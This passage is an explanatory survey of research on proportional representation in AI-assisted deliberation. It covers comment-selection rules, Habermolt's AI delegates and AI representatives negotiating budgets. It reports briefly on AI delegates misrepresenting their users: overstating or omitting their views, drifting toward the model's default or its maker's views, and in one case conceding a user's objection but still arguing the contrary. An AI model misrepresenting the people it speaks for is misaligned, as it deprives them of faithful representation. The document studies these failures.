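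For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". After the algorithm produces a slate, participants would vote on it alongside other participants' statements. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR violation. Otherwise, they could run the process again or select a slate from the participants' own statements. However wrong the model was, the result would be no worse than that of a process without AI-written statements.

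In the example above, this check would work if at least one of the 25 minority members had written down their shared view, because all 25 would then rate it at 6. It would miss an objection that nobody had written down. It also takes up participants' time. If 100 people each wrote one statement and rated everyone else's, they would give 9,900 ratings in total, so in a large group each person could rate only a small selection.

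## Choosing which comments a deliberation sees

A deliberation aid can also leave opinions in people's own words and only choose which to show, as the platforms Polis and Remesh do. Participants write short comments on a question and say whether they agree with other people's comments, and the platform highlights a few of the comments. Taiwan's government used Polis for a public discussion that led to new rules for Uber.

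Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, point out that choosing comments from such votes is the same problem as electing a committee from approval ballots. JR therefore applies directly, with a quota of n/k when a platform highlights k comments for n participants.

### Popular, polite and bridging comments

The simplest ranking is by popularity. Polis lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them. As Halpern and colleagues note, this list can leave 49% of participants unrepresented, just as the greedy rule can. A second Polis procedure groups participants with similar votes and picks comments that distinguish each group, but it has no formal guarantee.

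Other platforms rank comments by civility. News sites including the New York Times have filtered or reordered comments using the classifiers in Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, which score a comment from its text alone. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli et al., 2025) cites evidence that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English and comments about experiences of racism.

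A third approach, called bridging, favours comments that appeal to people who usually disagree. The social network X uses a version of it to select fact-checks. A simple bridging score is a comment's approval rate in the political camp that approves of it least. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) observes that bridging builds in a definition of what makes a statement representative, and that platforms rarely make such choices explicit.

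All three rankings can leave a quota-sized group without a highlighted comment it supports. The table below adapts an example by Revel and colleagues. Twelve people have voted on seven comments, and the platform will highlight three, so the quota is four people.

| Participants | Comments a, b, c | Comment d | Comments e, f, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on the left | agree | – | – |
| 1 on the left | agree | – | agree |
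| 4 on the right | – | agree | – |
| 1 on the right | – | agree | agree |
| Approvals per comment | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Lowest approval rate in either camp | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |

Popularity selects a, b and c, so the five people on the right get no comment they agree with, although all of them agree with d. Bridging selects e, f and g, the only comments with support in both camps, and leaves ten people without a comment they agree with. A civility classifier does not use the votes. If a, e and f are the most polite comments, the four people who agree only with d are left out. All three lists violate JR, which in this example requires d and at least one of a, b and c.

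### JR as a constraint on ranking

Revel and colleagues propose that platforms keep their preferred score but choose only among lists that satisfy JR. The price of JR is the highest total score of any list divided by the highest total score of a list that satisfies JR. In the example, requiring JR lowers the highest popularity score from 21 approvals to 19 (for the list a, b and d), a price of 1.11. It lowers the highest bridging score from 3/7 to 1/7, a price of 3.

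In the worst case, requiring JR lowers the bridging score of the selected comments by a factor of k, the number of comments selected. For text classifier scores, the factor has no limit, because the comments that JR requires may all have scores close to zero.

Requiring JR lowers the score less when opinion divides into a few groups, which is also the situation bridging is meant for. Suppose participants form γ groups, fewer than k, and each group has a comment that all its members support. Revel and colleagues prove that, whatever the score, the best possible list then scores at most k/(k − γ) times as much as the best list that satisfies JR. A list with one such comment from each group satisfies JR however the platform fills the other k − γ places, because everyone agrees with something on it. If the platform fills those places with the highest-scoring comments, the list keeps at least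 (k − γ)/k of the best possible score. With two groups, the limit on the ratio is 3 for a list of three comments, which the example reaches, but only 1.33 for a list of eight.

Finding the best list that satisfies JR is computationally hard, so Revel and colleagues use an approximate algorithm called GreedyCC. It repeatedly adds the comment with the most supporters among people who support none of the comments chosen so far, until no comment has at least n/k such supporters. The list then satisfies JR, and the algorithm fills the remaining places by score.

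They tested it on two Remesh sessions from summer 2024, in which about 300 Americans each answered questions on campus protests. For each of ten questions, they selected eight comments, usually from about 300, so the quota was about 38 people for most questions. The bridging score used three camps (left, centre and right). The Perspective score averaged seven attributes of the text, such as compassion and reasoning.

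| Ranking | Questions on which it met JR unaided | People with no comment they agree with, before → after GreedyCC | Average price of GreedyCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 3 of 10 | 18% → 5% | 1.05 |
| Bridging | 5 of 10 | 15% → 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective | 10 of 10 | 5% → 2% | 1.18 |

The prices were low because one or two comments were enough to satisfy JR on every question, which left at least six places to fill by score. The highest price was avoidable because the Perspective lists already satisfied JR. The true price of JR there was 1, and the loss came from GreedyCC replacing comments that could have stayed. A platform could check for JR first and run GreedyCC only if the check fails.

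A list of comments can satisfy JR and still leave many people unrepresented. On the question of how administrators had handled the protests, 23% of the 308 people supported none of the comments on the bridging list. That is about 70 people, well above the quota of 39, but the list still satisfied JR because no single comment had the support of 39 of them.

Surprisingly, a classifier that never used the votes did best on JR. Revel and colleagues suggest that comments with qualities such as compassion may appeal to more kinds of people than comments chosen by a score built around three political camps. They also mention a less favourable explanation, that most of the votes were predictions and the prediction model may have favoured long comments, which Perspective also tends to score highly.

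### When most votes are missing

In the Taiwanese discussion, participants submitted 197 comments but each voted on fewer than 11 on average, about 5% of the total. Remesh fills such gaps with a model that uses the comments' text and existing votes to estimate the probability that each person agrees with each comment. Revel and colleagues converted these probabilities into approvals using a cut-off of 0.5.

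JR then holds for the predicted approvals, but wrong predictions can break it for the actual ones, in the same ways as delegates' errors. If the model misses support for a comment, the group behind it can appear to fall below the quota. If the model predicts support that does not exist, it can hide a violation. Suppose the platform in the example highlights a, b and c, and the model makes two mistakes in 84 predictions, wrongly predicting that two of the people on the right agree with a. Only three supporters of d then appear to agree with none of the highlighted comments, so the list passes the check, although the actual number is five.

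Halpern and colleagues avoid predictions by controlling which comments each participant votes on. Fixing these assignments in advance does not work well. Suppose the list has two places, half the participants agree only with comment 1, and the other half agree with both 2 and 3. JR requires comment 1, but all three have 50% support, so the platform can tell them apart only by asking the same person about at least two of them. Nobody knows in advance which pairs matter, and 197 comments form 19,306 pairs. For some longer lists, the number of responses that a fixed plan needs grows at least as fast as the 11th power of the number of comments.

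Their adaptive method keeps a provisional list of comments and shows it to each new participant along with some other comments. It swaps a comment in when the votes suggest that this would raise the list's score under Proportional Approval Voting. With enough participants, the resulting list satisfies EJR with high probability, but the number needed for this guarantee can be unrealistic. For 197 comments, eight places on the list and 20 votes per person, the formula in their theorem gives more than 100 billion participants for 95% certainty.

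The practical case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Halpern and colleagues simulated it on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 voters, using predicted votes only to fill gaps in the old data. In 83% of cases, an improved version using 20 votes per person met a condition that guarantees EJR. Picking the most popular comments met that condition in only 62% of cases, even with everyone's votes on every comment.

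Random voting errors have a limited effect on coverage, the share of people who agree with at least one selected comment. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage on 18 Polis discussions and 100 synthetic ones. Flipping 10% of all votes left coverage at 95% to 97% of its level with accurate votes. When each person also voted on only about one batch of 20 comments, coverage fell to 70% to 80%. With five batches, it recovered to 85% to 95%.

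These errors were independent, but a prediction model may make the same mistake about everyone in a group. More votes from other people would not correct that mistake, and coverage can stay high even when one group loses its only comment.

Organisers can sometimes verify JR without guessing the missing votes. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) proves that a computer can quickly check whether a list is certain to satisfy JR however the missing votes turn out. With 5% of the votes, few lists would pass. A final round in which everyone votes on the selected comments would make JR much easier to verify, because a violation needs at least n/k people who agree with none of those comments. With eight comments, JR is certain if fewer than 12.5% of participants agree with none of them, whatever participants think of the comments they never saw.

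### How much of the list JR controls

In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out that when a platform selects seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to satisfy JR, in which case the other five can be anything. In the Remesh experiment, JR left at least six of the eight places unconstrained.

The unconstrained places can distort how the list represents opinion. Suppose two people agree with comments p and q, a third agrees with r and s, and the list has three places. The list p, r, s satisfies JR but gives the third person two of the three places. BJR's balanced matching rules this out. Hafid and colleagues add a condition, DiverseBJR, which discourages comments with nearly the same pattern of votes. They do not prove that a list satisfying it always exists, and their algorithms only approximate both conditions.

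They compared these methods with popularity, bridging, random selection and an algorithm that selects only for variety, using six of the Remesh questions. On the two most divisive questions, DiverseBJR typically left the fewest people without a comment they supported when the list had two or three comments. On somewhat longer lists, the variety algorithm sometimes did better than JR and BJR. Popularity did about as well as random selection or worse, probably because the most popular comments tend to share the same supporters. Bridging did better than popularity but usually worse than the JR-based methods, and it requires data on people's political leanings.

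To check that predicted votes had not produced these results, Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on 174 British discussion groups of five people, who had voted on every opinion in their group. The pattern was similar, except that popularity did best when only one opinion was selected. This exception follows from the definitions, though they call it unexpected. With one place, the quota is the whole group, so JR rarely requires anything, and the opinion with the most supporters always represents the most people.

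### Selection rules that voters can recompute

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue in *Rules Before Oracles* that when the selected arguments inform a binding vote, participants must be able to find out why their comments were left out. They reject any selection method whose results voters cannot reproduce from public data, however well it performs.

Their own rule produces one list of arguments for each side of a proposal. An argument's score is its number of endorsements, plus α times the endorsements of the arguments it reinforces, plus β times the endorsements of those it rebuts. In their example, a city votes on extending its night buses. The argument that night buses reduce drink-driving has 31 endorsements and rebuts a noise complaint that has 9, so with β = 0.5 it scores 35.5. The rule selects arguments without using a model to read their text. Each voter can change α and β.

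The rule does not guarantee JR. If each voter endorses one argument, listing the K most endorsed arguments on a side satisfies JR for that side's voters, because K + 1 arguments cannot each have at least 1/K of the endorsements. But the rule's extra terms can break this guarantee. Suppose 100 supporters of a proposal each endorse one of four arguments, which receive 60, 34, 3 and 3 endorsements, and three arguments can be listed. If both small arguments rebut an opposing argument with 80 endorsements, each scores 43, and the argument with 34 endorsements is left out even though the voters who endorsed it meet the quota.

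Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 runs with simulated voters, measuring the share of all the reasons raised so far that each voter's list contained. This share was only 3.5 percentage points below that of a near-ideal selector, but random lists did equally well when every argument gave real reasons. When a coalition of a quarter of the electorate flooded the debate with similar arguments, the share fell from 81% to 34%, or to 44% if the rule weighted links between arguments by how many different people had asserted them. Unlike JR, this measure counts a rare reason as much as a common one, but it does not show how many people agree with anything on the list.

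### Selecting comments or summarising them

Language models' summaries tend to cover minority views less well, although a written summary could mention views whose supporters are too few to claim a place on a list. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on ten questions, using 3,000 opinions from US participants. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary. A small judge model trained on these ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

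The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summary scored lower for those who said yes. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and up to 0.08 on tariffs, which is equivalent to about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale. For opinions that an algorithm identified as having unusual content, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen opinions.

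These gaps are consistent but mostly small, and the judge is imperfect. Its scores correlated with people's own ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. Many people who considered themselves a minority expressed uncertainty, and the judge may simply give lower scores to vague opinions. The current version of the study found no meaningful effect of the order of opinions on the summary, although Enríquez and colleagues cite the study as evidence of one.

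The gaps also don't show that summaries violate JR. The two ways of identifying minorities picked out almost entirely different people, and neither grouped people by shared views. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a proportional rule would guarantee that person no representation unless enough others agreed. Testing a summary for JR would require people to vote on its individual statements, as they already do with comments on Polis and Remesh.

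## Habermolt: agents that deliberate while their users are away

Selecting comments puts several opinions side by side, but some groups need a single text they can all accept. The Habermas Machine, a deliberation aid, drafts such texts for people who take part themselves. Habermolt, a public platform described in a May 2026 paper, also aims for one consensus statement, but AI delegates write the opinions and rank the drafts while their users are away.

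### The Habermas Machine

Researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler introduced the Habermas Machine in 2024. As in the discussions Jarrett and colleagues studied, small groups in the UK wrote opinions, criticised a draft and received a revised one. For each draft, one language model wrote candidate statements. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combined the predictions. The participants then ranked the leading candidates themselves.

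Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the size of each side, but the revised statements gave minorities more than their share, possibly because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. Jarrett and colleagues suspected the opposite for lone dissenters.

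Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that statements by AI and by human mediators did not differ significantly in how far they included the minority position. However, the weight of an opinion in a text is not representation in the sense of JR, because a minority can supply a quarter of a statement's content and still reject the statement.

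The predicted rankings contributed most to the statements' popularity. A small model trained for this task predicted rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time. Tessler and colleagues warn that if the predictions are less accurate for some people, such as those who write non-standard English, the result will be unfair even if the voting rule is fair.

### How Habermolt works

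On Habermolt, a deliberation has no fixed group or rounds, and agents can join at any time. *Habermolt* describes the process:

1. The agent interviews its user in a casual chat and saves what it learns in a memory, a text document that it uses for every topic.
2. At intervals the user sets, the agent reviews the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews the user on that topic first.
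3. The agent uses its memory to write an opinion of two to four sentences.
4. It reads all the opinions and may propose a consensus statement.
5. It ranks all the proposed statements, and the Schulze method selects the winner.
6. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner.

The platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents by the time of the paper. Its own agents run on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but users can also connect agents hosted elsewhere.

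The instructions for opinions forbid hedging. If the memory gives no indication of a view, the agent must say it has no clear position rather than write a generic answer. The instructions for statements ask for common ground across all perspectives, so even an agent with a minority view has to look for a middle position.

For each pair of statements, the Schulze method counts how many agents prefer each one. A statement that beats every other in these comparisons wins. If the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method compares chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and A finishes above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

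Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, proves that near-copies of an option do not distort the result as long as voters rank the copies next to each other. This helps when similar agents write similar statements. But Habermolt inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agent reconsiders. A better version of a minority's favourite statement therefore starts halfway down the minority's own lists rather than next to the original. Schulze's proof also does not cover copied voters, and Low and Duys, who built Habermolt, acknowledge in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that one person could send in several agents.

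### How similar the agents' opinions are

To test for homogenization, the researchers measured the cosine similarity of opinions within each deliberation. Each text is represented as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Standard deviation | Opinions |
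|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, without involving the user | 0.745 | 0.117 | 766 |
| Agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 0.095 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 0.077 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had what the paper calls a substantial memory, but the threshold for "substantial" was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

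Opinions based on longer memories tended to be slightly more similar to the others rather than more distinctive (the rank correlation between memory length and similarity was +0.15). Users with long memories may be more alike, or the extra text may not concern the topic. The second explanation fits the digital twins discussed earlier, which gained little from 500 answers on other subjects.

The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 suggests that topic interviews help, but it rests on 33 opinions and doesn't compare opinions written for the same user with and without an interview. People who sit through an interview may have stronger or more unusual views, so differences between users might explain the whole gap, though the paper argues they cannot. The two averages may also cover different topics, and a narrow question would produce similar answers from anyone.

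The result for agents hosted elsewhere suggests that the similarity is not limited to Gemini, although the researchers only presume that those agents use a wider range of models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found similar overlap in creative writing. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most appeared to fall into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

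*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this description and finds many distinct minority metaphors in the same data. It also shows that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 0.8, the earlier paper's threshold for convergence, because they answered the same prompt. A similarity of 0.745 on Habermolt is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Without opinions written by the users themselves, nobody knows what the correct figure would be.

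Opinions with similar wording can also reflect opposite preferences. "Technical safety governance is a job for governments" and "Technical safety governance is a job for companies" share most of their words, but people who hold these opinions would rank many statements in opposite orders. Conversely, agents could word their opinions differently and submit identical rankings. Only the rankings affect the winner, so the similarity scores do not measure the rate of drift. To measure it, researchers would need users to rank the statements themselves.

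A study of survey answers comes closer to measuring preferences. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas questions from national surveys. Some questions asked for the top two options from a list. With GPT-6-sol, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents from the same group. The personas were fictional, so agents that had interviewed real people might do better.

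### Few users correct their agents

Only 8 of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have looked at it. Low and Duys found that people do not bother to check their agents when the outcome will not change anything. Habermolt emails users each week about the action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them, but getting users to return proved at least as hard as representing them.

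At this rate, corrections would do little for a minority. If 30% of a group's delegates drift and 9% of the affected users correct them, drift falls only to about 27%, still above the 20% that the 25 supporters of project D could tolerate in the budget example. Users might correct serious errors more often, but the platform's data do not show whether they do.

In the few recorded complaints, some agents had overstated a user's view. One user changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Other agents had left out part of a position, like a ballot that omits one of the voter's approvals. For example, one user wanted to support open-source models, released after a delay, as well as proprietary ones. Asking the agent for a rewrite did not always help. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point but still argued for world government,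 and the user gave up.

A correction usually updates the agent's memory and so affects its later opinions, but the platform does not apply it to similar deliberations the agent has already joined, so users of more active agents have more old mistakes to find. Low and Duys warn that without corrections, an agent comes to reflect the company that built its model instead of its user.

### Why one statement cannot guarantee proportionality

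Even with perfect delegates, a single winning statement cannot be divided between groups in proportion to their size. Suppose 75 people favour statement M, 25 favour statement N, and everyone ranks a compromise C second. M beats both N and C by 75 to 25, so the Schulze method selects it. This does not violate JR, because with one winner the quota is the whole group.

Blair and Larson make proportionality possible by choosing the statement by lottery. Their condition, the ex-ante core, lets each group control a share of the probability equal to its share of the population. Write uᵢ(p) for person i's expected utility from lottery p. The lottery is in the core if no group S has an alternative p′ for which

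(|S|/n) × uᵢ(p′) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every member i, with strict inequality for at least one.

In the example, suppose people value their own side's statement at 1, the other side's at 0 and the compromise at c. Adopting M outright is not in the core, because it gives the minority 0, while a quarter of the probability placed on N would give each minority member 0.25. If c is below 0.5, a lottery with a 75% chance of M and a 25% chance of N is in the core. If c is at least 0.75, adopting C outright is in the core, so a single statement can be proportional in this sense when people value the compromise highly enough.

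Everyone ranks C second whether c is 0.1 or 0.9, so a ranking rule cannot distinguish these cases. Whenever c is below 0.75, none of the three statements is in the core on its own, so no ranking rule that selects one statement can guarantee this form of proportionality. A lottery can guarantee it, but only before the draw, since one side may reject the statement drawn. Fish and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting a slate of statements.

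When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson maximise the utility of the least satisfied person. They estimate each person's utility from how likely a language model would be to write the statement when given that person's opinion. By this measure, their method served the worst-off person better than the Habermas Machine did. In the example, it would choose C. But it would do the same if only one person in 100 favoured N, so it protects dissenters regardless of how many there are.

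### The case for consensus

A single statement can still be useful if it is a step towards a decision. Tessler and colleagues intend the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, revise and reject, not as binding policy. A statement can also record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, leaving the disagreement for a later vote or negotiation. Some tasks, such as writing a party platform, require one agreed text, and a slate would only postpone the bargaining. Groups were also less divided after using the Habermas Machine, but not after unmediated discussion.

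This case is weaker for Habermolt because it depends on people reading the drafts and objecting to them. In the Habermas Machine, minorities gained extra weight after participants wrote critiques. Habermolt replaces those critiques with edits to the agent's work, which few users make.

An alternative is to report disagreement as a finding. *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system in which agents with different stakeholder personas discuss a policy. If the agents do not reach agreement, policymakers receive the reasons behind each position instead of a forced consensus.

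### Ten ways to produce the statement

The Habermolt paper compared its method with nine others on the same ten deliberations. For each agent, two language models judged whether a method's statement or a baseline statement better fitted the agent's memory and opinion. The baseline came from a single call to a model, which read all the opinions and wrote the position it predicted a majority would endorse. A method's representativeness is the share of these comparisons it won, excluding those where the verdict changed with the order of the statements. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

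| Method | Representativeness (GPT-5.4 mini / Claude Haiku 4.5) | Actionability (same judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry instead of Schulze | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Single call, baseline | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single call, "be specific" | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Single call, strongest position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| 15 varied candidates from one model, agents rank | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
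| Strong-position candidates, agents rank | 14% / 23% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Candidates based on each agent's own opinion, agents rank | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| Same candidates, judge picks the most acceptable of the top three | 23% / 42% | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Same candidates, judge picks the most disagreeable | 13% / 11% | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Bradley–Terry, a statistical model that estimates each statement's strength from pairwise comparisons, did almost as well as Schulze on the same rankings.

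The paper concludes that representativeness and actionability trade off, since naming an actor or a deadline loses some agents' support. Low and Duys likewise describe winning statements as often bland. But the two judges gave very different results for the "be specific" statements. GPT preferred them to the baseline for only 26% of agents. Claude preferred them for 87%, close to Claude's score for Habermolt's own method, so by Claude's judgments specific statements lost little support.

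For minorities, the larger problem is that representativeness here measures only how many people prefer a statement. In the earlier example, M would win 75% of comparisons with the compromise C while leaving the minority with nothing. The "strongest position" prompt asked for a view that a substantial minority or slim majority holds passionately, so its lower score does not show that it served minorities badly. Separate scores for each camp would show which methods served minorities badly. The judges also relied on the agents' memories and opinions, so they could not detect an agent that had misunderstood its user.

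### Whether simulated deliberators respond to one another

Habermolt's agents read one another's opinions but do not talk to each other, though its builders suggest direct discussion as a possible extension. The study by Jang and colleagues casts doubt on what such discussions would add. They grouped six persona agents, three on each side of a policy question, and had each speak once per round for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides.

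The researchers then repeated the test with agents that could see only their own earlier contributions. In five of the six models, the rooms ended with almost the same average split as before, so most of the shift did not depend on hearing other agents. Rooms that started with all six agents on one side also ended with splits close to those of rooms that started evenly divided. Rooms tended to end on the side that most personas had chosen when surveyed alone. If a minority's delegates behaved this way, they could drift towards the model's usual answer just by talking.

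A second test used South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, 59.3% favoured resuming before the final three-day session and 59.2% afterwards. For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. After the simulated discussions, a majority of agents favoured halting construction under all six models. The simulation was much simpler than the real session, which included experts and moderators, so the agents alone do not explain the difference.

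Agents in every model were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to another participant than when they gave no source. When the researchers attributed the same argument to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched. A group just below the quota might therefore struggle to reach it by persuading other people's delegates.

In all six models, restating an agent's starting position in one line sharply reduced how far the agent later moved from it. Habermolt's ranking instructions include the opinion the agent has already written, which may have a similar effect. This would help users whose agents understood them correctly, but it would also make an agent's initial mistake harder to correct.

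## Google DeepMind's budget discussions among AI representatives

In the Google DeepMind study by Anthis and colleagues, AI representatives argue over how to divide a budget. Unlike a single consensus statement, a budget can be divided between groups. The representatives take turns in a group chat, which Habermolt's agents do not.

Each representative first interviews the person it represents. It asks how they would divide the money among four priorities, then asks two more questions, and does not press for percentages. On the economy, for instance, the priorities are growth, protecting human jobs, taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income (UBI). Five representatives then discuss the budget in rounds, each sending one message per round. After every round, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts a budget, and the last draft becomes the final budget. A representative must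 not invent views for its person, but it may change the position it argues for if the discussion refutes the person's reasons.

### From written policies to budgets

Anthis and colleagues began with open-ended policies, but the agents agreed immediately, which left little influence to measure. One likely reason is that a written policy can include everyone's request. In one open-ended experiment, 1,000 groups of representatives each drafted three to ten rules for governing swarms of AI agents. The simulated people they represented found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group where nobody represented them.

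Budget shares must add up to 100%, so one priority can gain only if another loses. This makes it possible to see whose preferences the group followed.

### Which representatives had more influence

In the main experiment, AI representatives for 368 simulated people held 5,947 discussions on six AI policy topics. The researchers measured the similarity between each person's preferred budget p and the final budget x as 100 − ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − xⱼ|, where pⱼ and xⱼ are the percentages for priority j. If someone wants a 50/50/0/0 split and the group decides on 40/40/10/10, the similarity is 80.

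The researchers randomly varied the representatives' instructions, speaking order and underlying model. Representatives moved the budget closer to their person's preference when their instructions asked them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's percentages. Asking for more analytical arguments made no significant difference. Representatives who spoke later in each round also had more influence. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

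Anthis and colleagues report the sizes of these effects for a parallel run of 6,000 discussions in which all the representatives used Gemini models. The final budget's similarity to the preference of each person represented in the group averaged 75.0, compared with 68.8 for budgets from groups in which that person had no representative. Having a representative therefore raised the average similarity by about 6.2 points.

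A plain average of five people's budgets would have produced almost the same gain. If the final budget is a weighted average and one representative has weight w, the budget's distance from that person's preference is (1 − w) times the distance of the other four people's average. The budgets of other groups, which give a rough idea of that second distance, were 31.2 points away. The average weight is therefore about 6.2/31.2, or 20%. But this does not mean that the representatives had equal influence, because five weights that add up to 100% always average 20%. The same conversion gives a rough weight for each condition:

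| Condition | Similarity to the person's budget | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| No percentages → accurate percentages | 73.5 → 75.9 | 15% → 23% |
| Most cooperative → least cooperative | 73.5 → 76.5 | 15% → 25% |
| Speaking first → speaking fifth | 73.9 → 75.7 | 17% → 22% |
| Weakest → strongest Gemini model | 74.5 → 75.7 | 18% → 22% |
| 50 more words per message | +1.8 | +6 points |

The figures for cooperation and message length are linear extrapolations from the study's estimates. The effect of stating percentages may also be due to better information, since a representative without them has to guess what its person wants.

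The Policy Writer is told to write a budget that reflects what the representatives said, but its instructions contain no rule that everyone should count equally. It is also told to make real changes in each revision, usually by moving at least one priority by ten points or more, unless the group clearly favours the current draft. This may reward representatives that keep objecting.

### A proportionality test for divided budgets

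A group must reach the quota to claim a whole project, but there is no such threshold when a budget can be divided freely. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) defines proportionality for cases where each person wants all the money to go to one priority. If six people choose one priority, three choose another and one chooses a third, the priorities should receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the budget.

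*Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) extends this to people with mixed preferences. If k of n people each want at least a share γ of the budget to go to some priority, that priority should get at least γ × k/n. For example, if two people in five each want at least half the budget to go to job protection, it should get at least 20%.

Suppose one of five participants wants the whole budget to go to UBI and the other four want it all to go to growth. The test requires 20% for UBI and 80% for growth. Each representative argues for exactly what its participant wants, but the UBI supporter's representative is highly cooperative and has a weight of only 15%. UBI then gets 15% of the budget, five points less than the test requires. If that representative is instead highly uncooperative and has a weight of 25%, growth gets 75%, which is also five points too little.

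If five people have unequal weights, at least one has less than a fifth of the influence. If that person is the only supporter of a priority, the budget fails the test, however faithful the delegates are. The shortfall could be larger than in this example, because if the effects in the table add up, a highly cooperative representative that speaks first and gives no percentages would have a weight of about 7%. Organisers can randomise the speaking order so that its effects even out over many decisions, but people who prefer a polite, brief representative would still lose influence every time.

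The similarity score cannot replace this test, because a less proportional budget can have a higher average score. In the example, the proportional budget has a similarity of 80 for each growth supporter and 20 for the UBI supporter, averaging 68. Giving everything to growth raises the average to 80 and leaves the UBI supporter with nothing. Freeman and colleagues note the same problem with the rule that minimises people's total distance from the outcome. If 100 people want all the money for one priority and 99 want it all for another, this rule gives everything to the first.

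People would get equal weight more directly if each representative submitted a budget after the discussion and a public formula averaged the budgets. Of the eight rules Elkind and colleagues compare, only averaging always satisfies their proportionality condition. Arguments could still change the budgets representatives submit, but a long message would not count for more in the final calculation.

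### What 746 participants thought

Anthis and colleagues also tested the process with 746 people in the US. Each person tried three procedures in random order, each on a different topic:

- **Direct discussion:** the person joined the chat, but the other participants were AI agents playing simulated people.
- **Representatives:** an AI agent interviewed the person and argued for them in the chat.
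- **Single AI:** the Policy Writer interviewed the person, then wrote the budget without any discussion.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representatives and 6.1 for the single AI. The study's main figures are that representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a satisfaction questionnaire, and 82% on a fairness questionnaire. On the satisfaction questionnaire, representatives scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The fairness questionnaire asked, for instance, whether the process was free of bias and whether people had influenced the outcome. On fairness, the remaining difference between representatives and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

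Representatives did less well on other measures of satisfaction. They closed about 58% of the gap when people compared the three procedures directly, and 40% in ratings collected during the discussions. None of these percentages measures how much of the budget people secured. The study did not include a discussion among people, so the percentages do not compare representatives with one. Participants who were asked to imagine such a discussion were evenly split over whether they would prefer it to representatives.

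Participants' own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 points with direct discussion and 13.9 with representatives. Participants apparently learned something from reading the discussion, although Lazar and Manuali had worried that people with AI representatives would lose the chance to reconsider. Some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency. But if participants' views did change, a representative that faithfully argued for the original budget would be defending one that its person no longer wanted.

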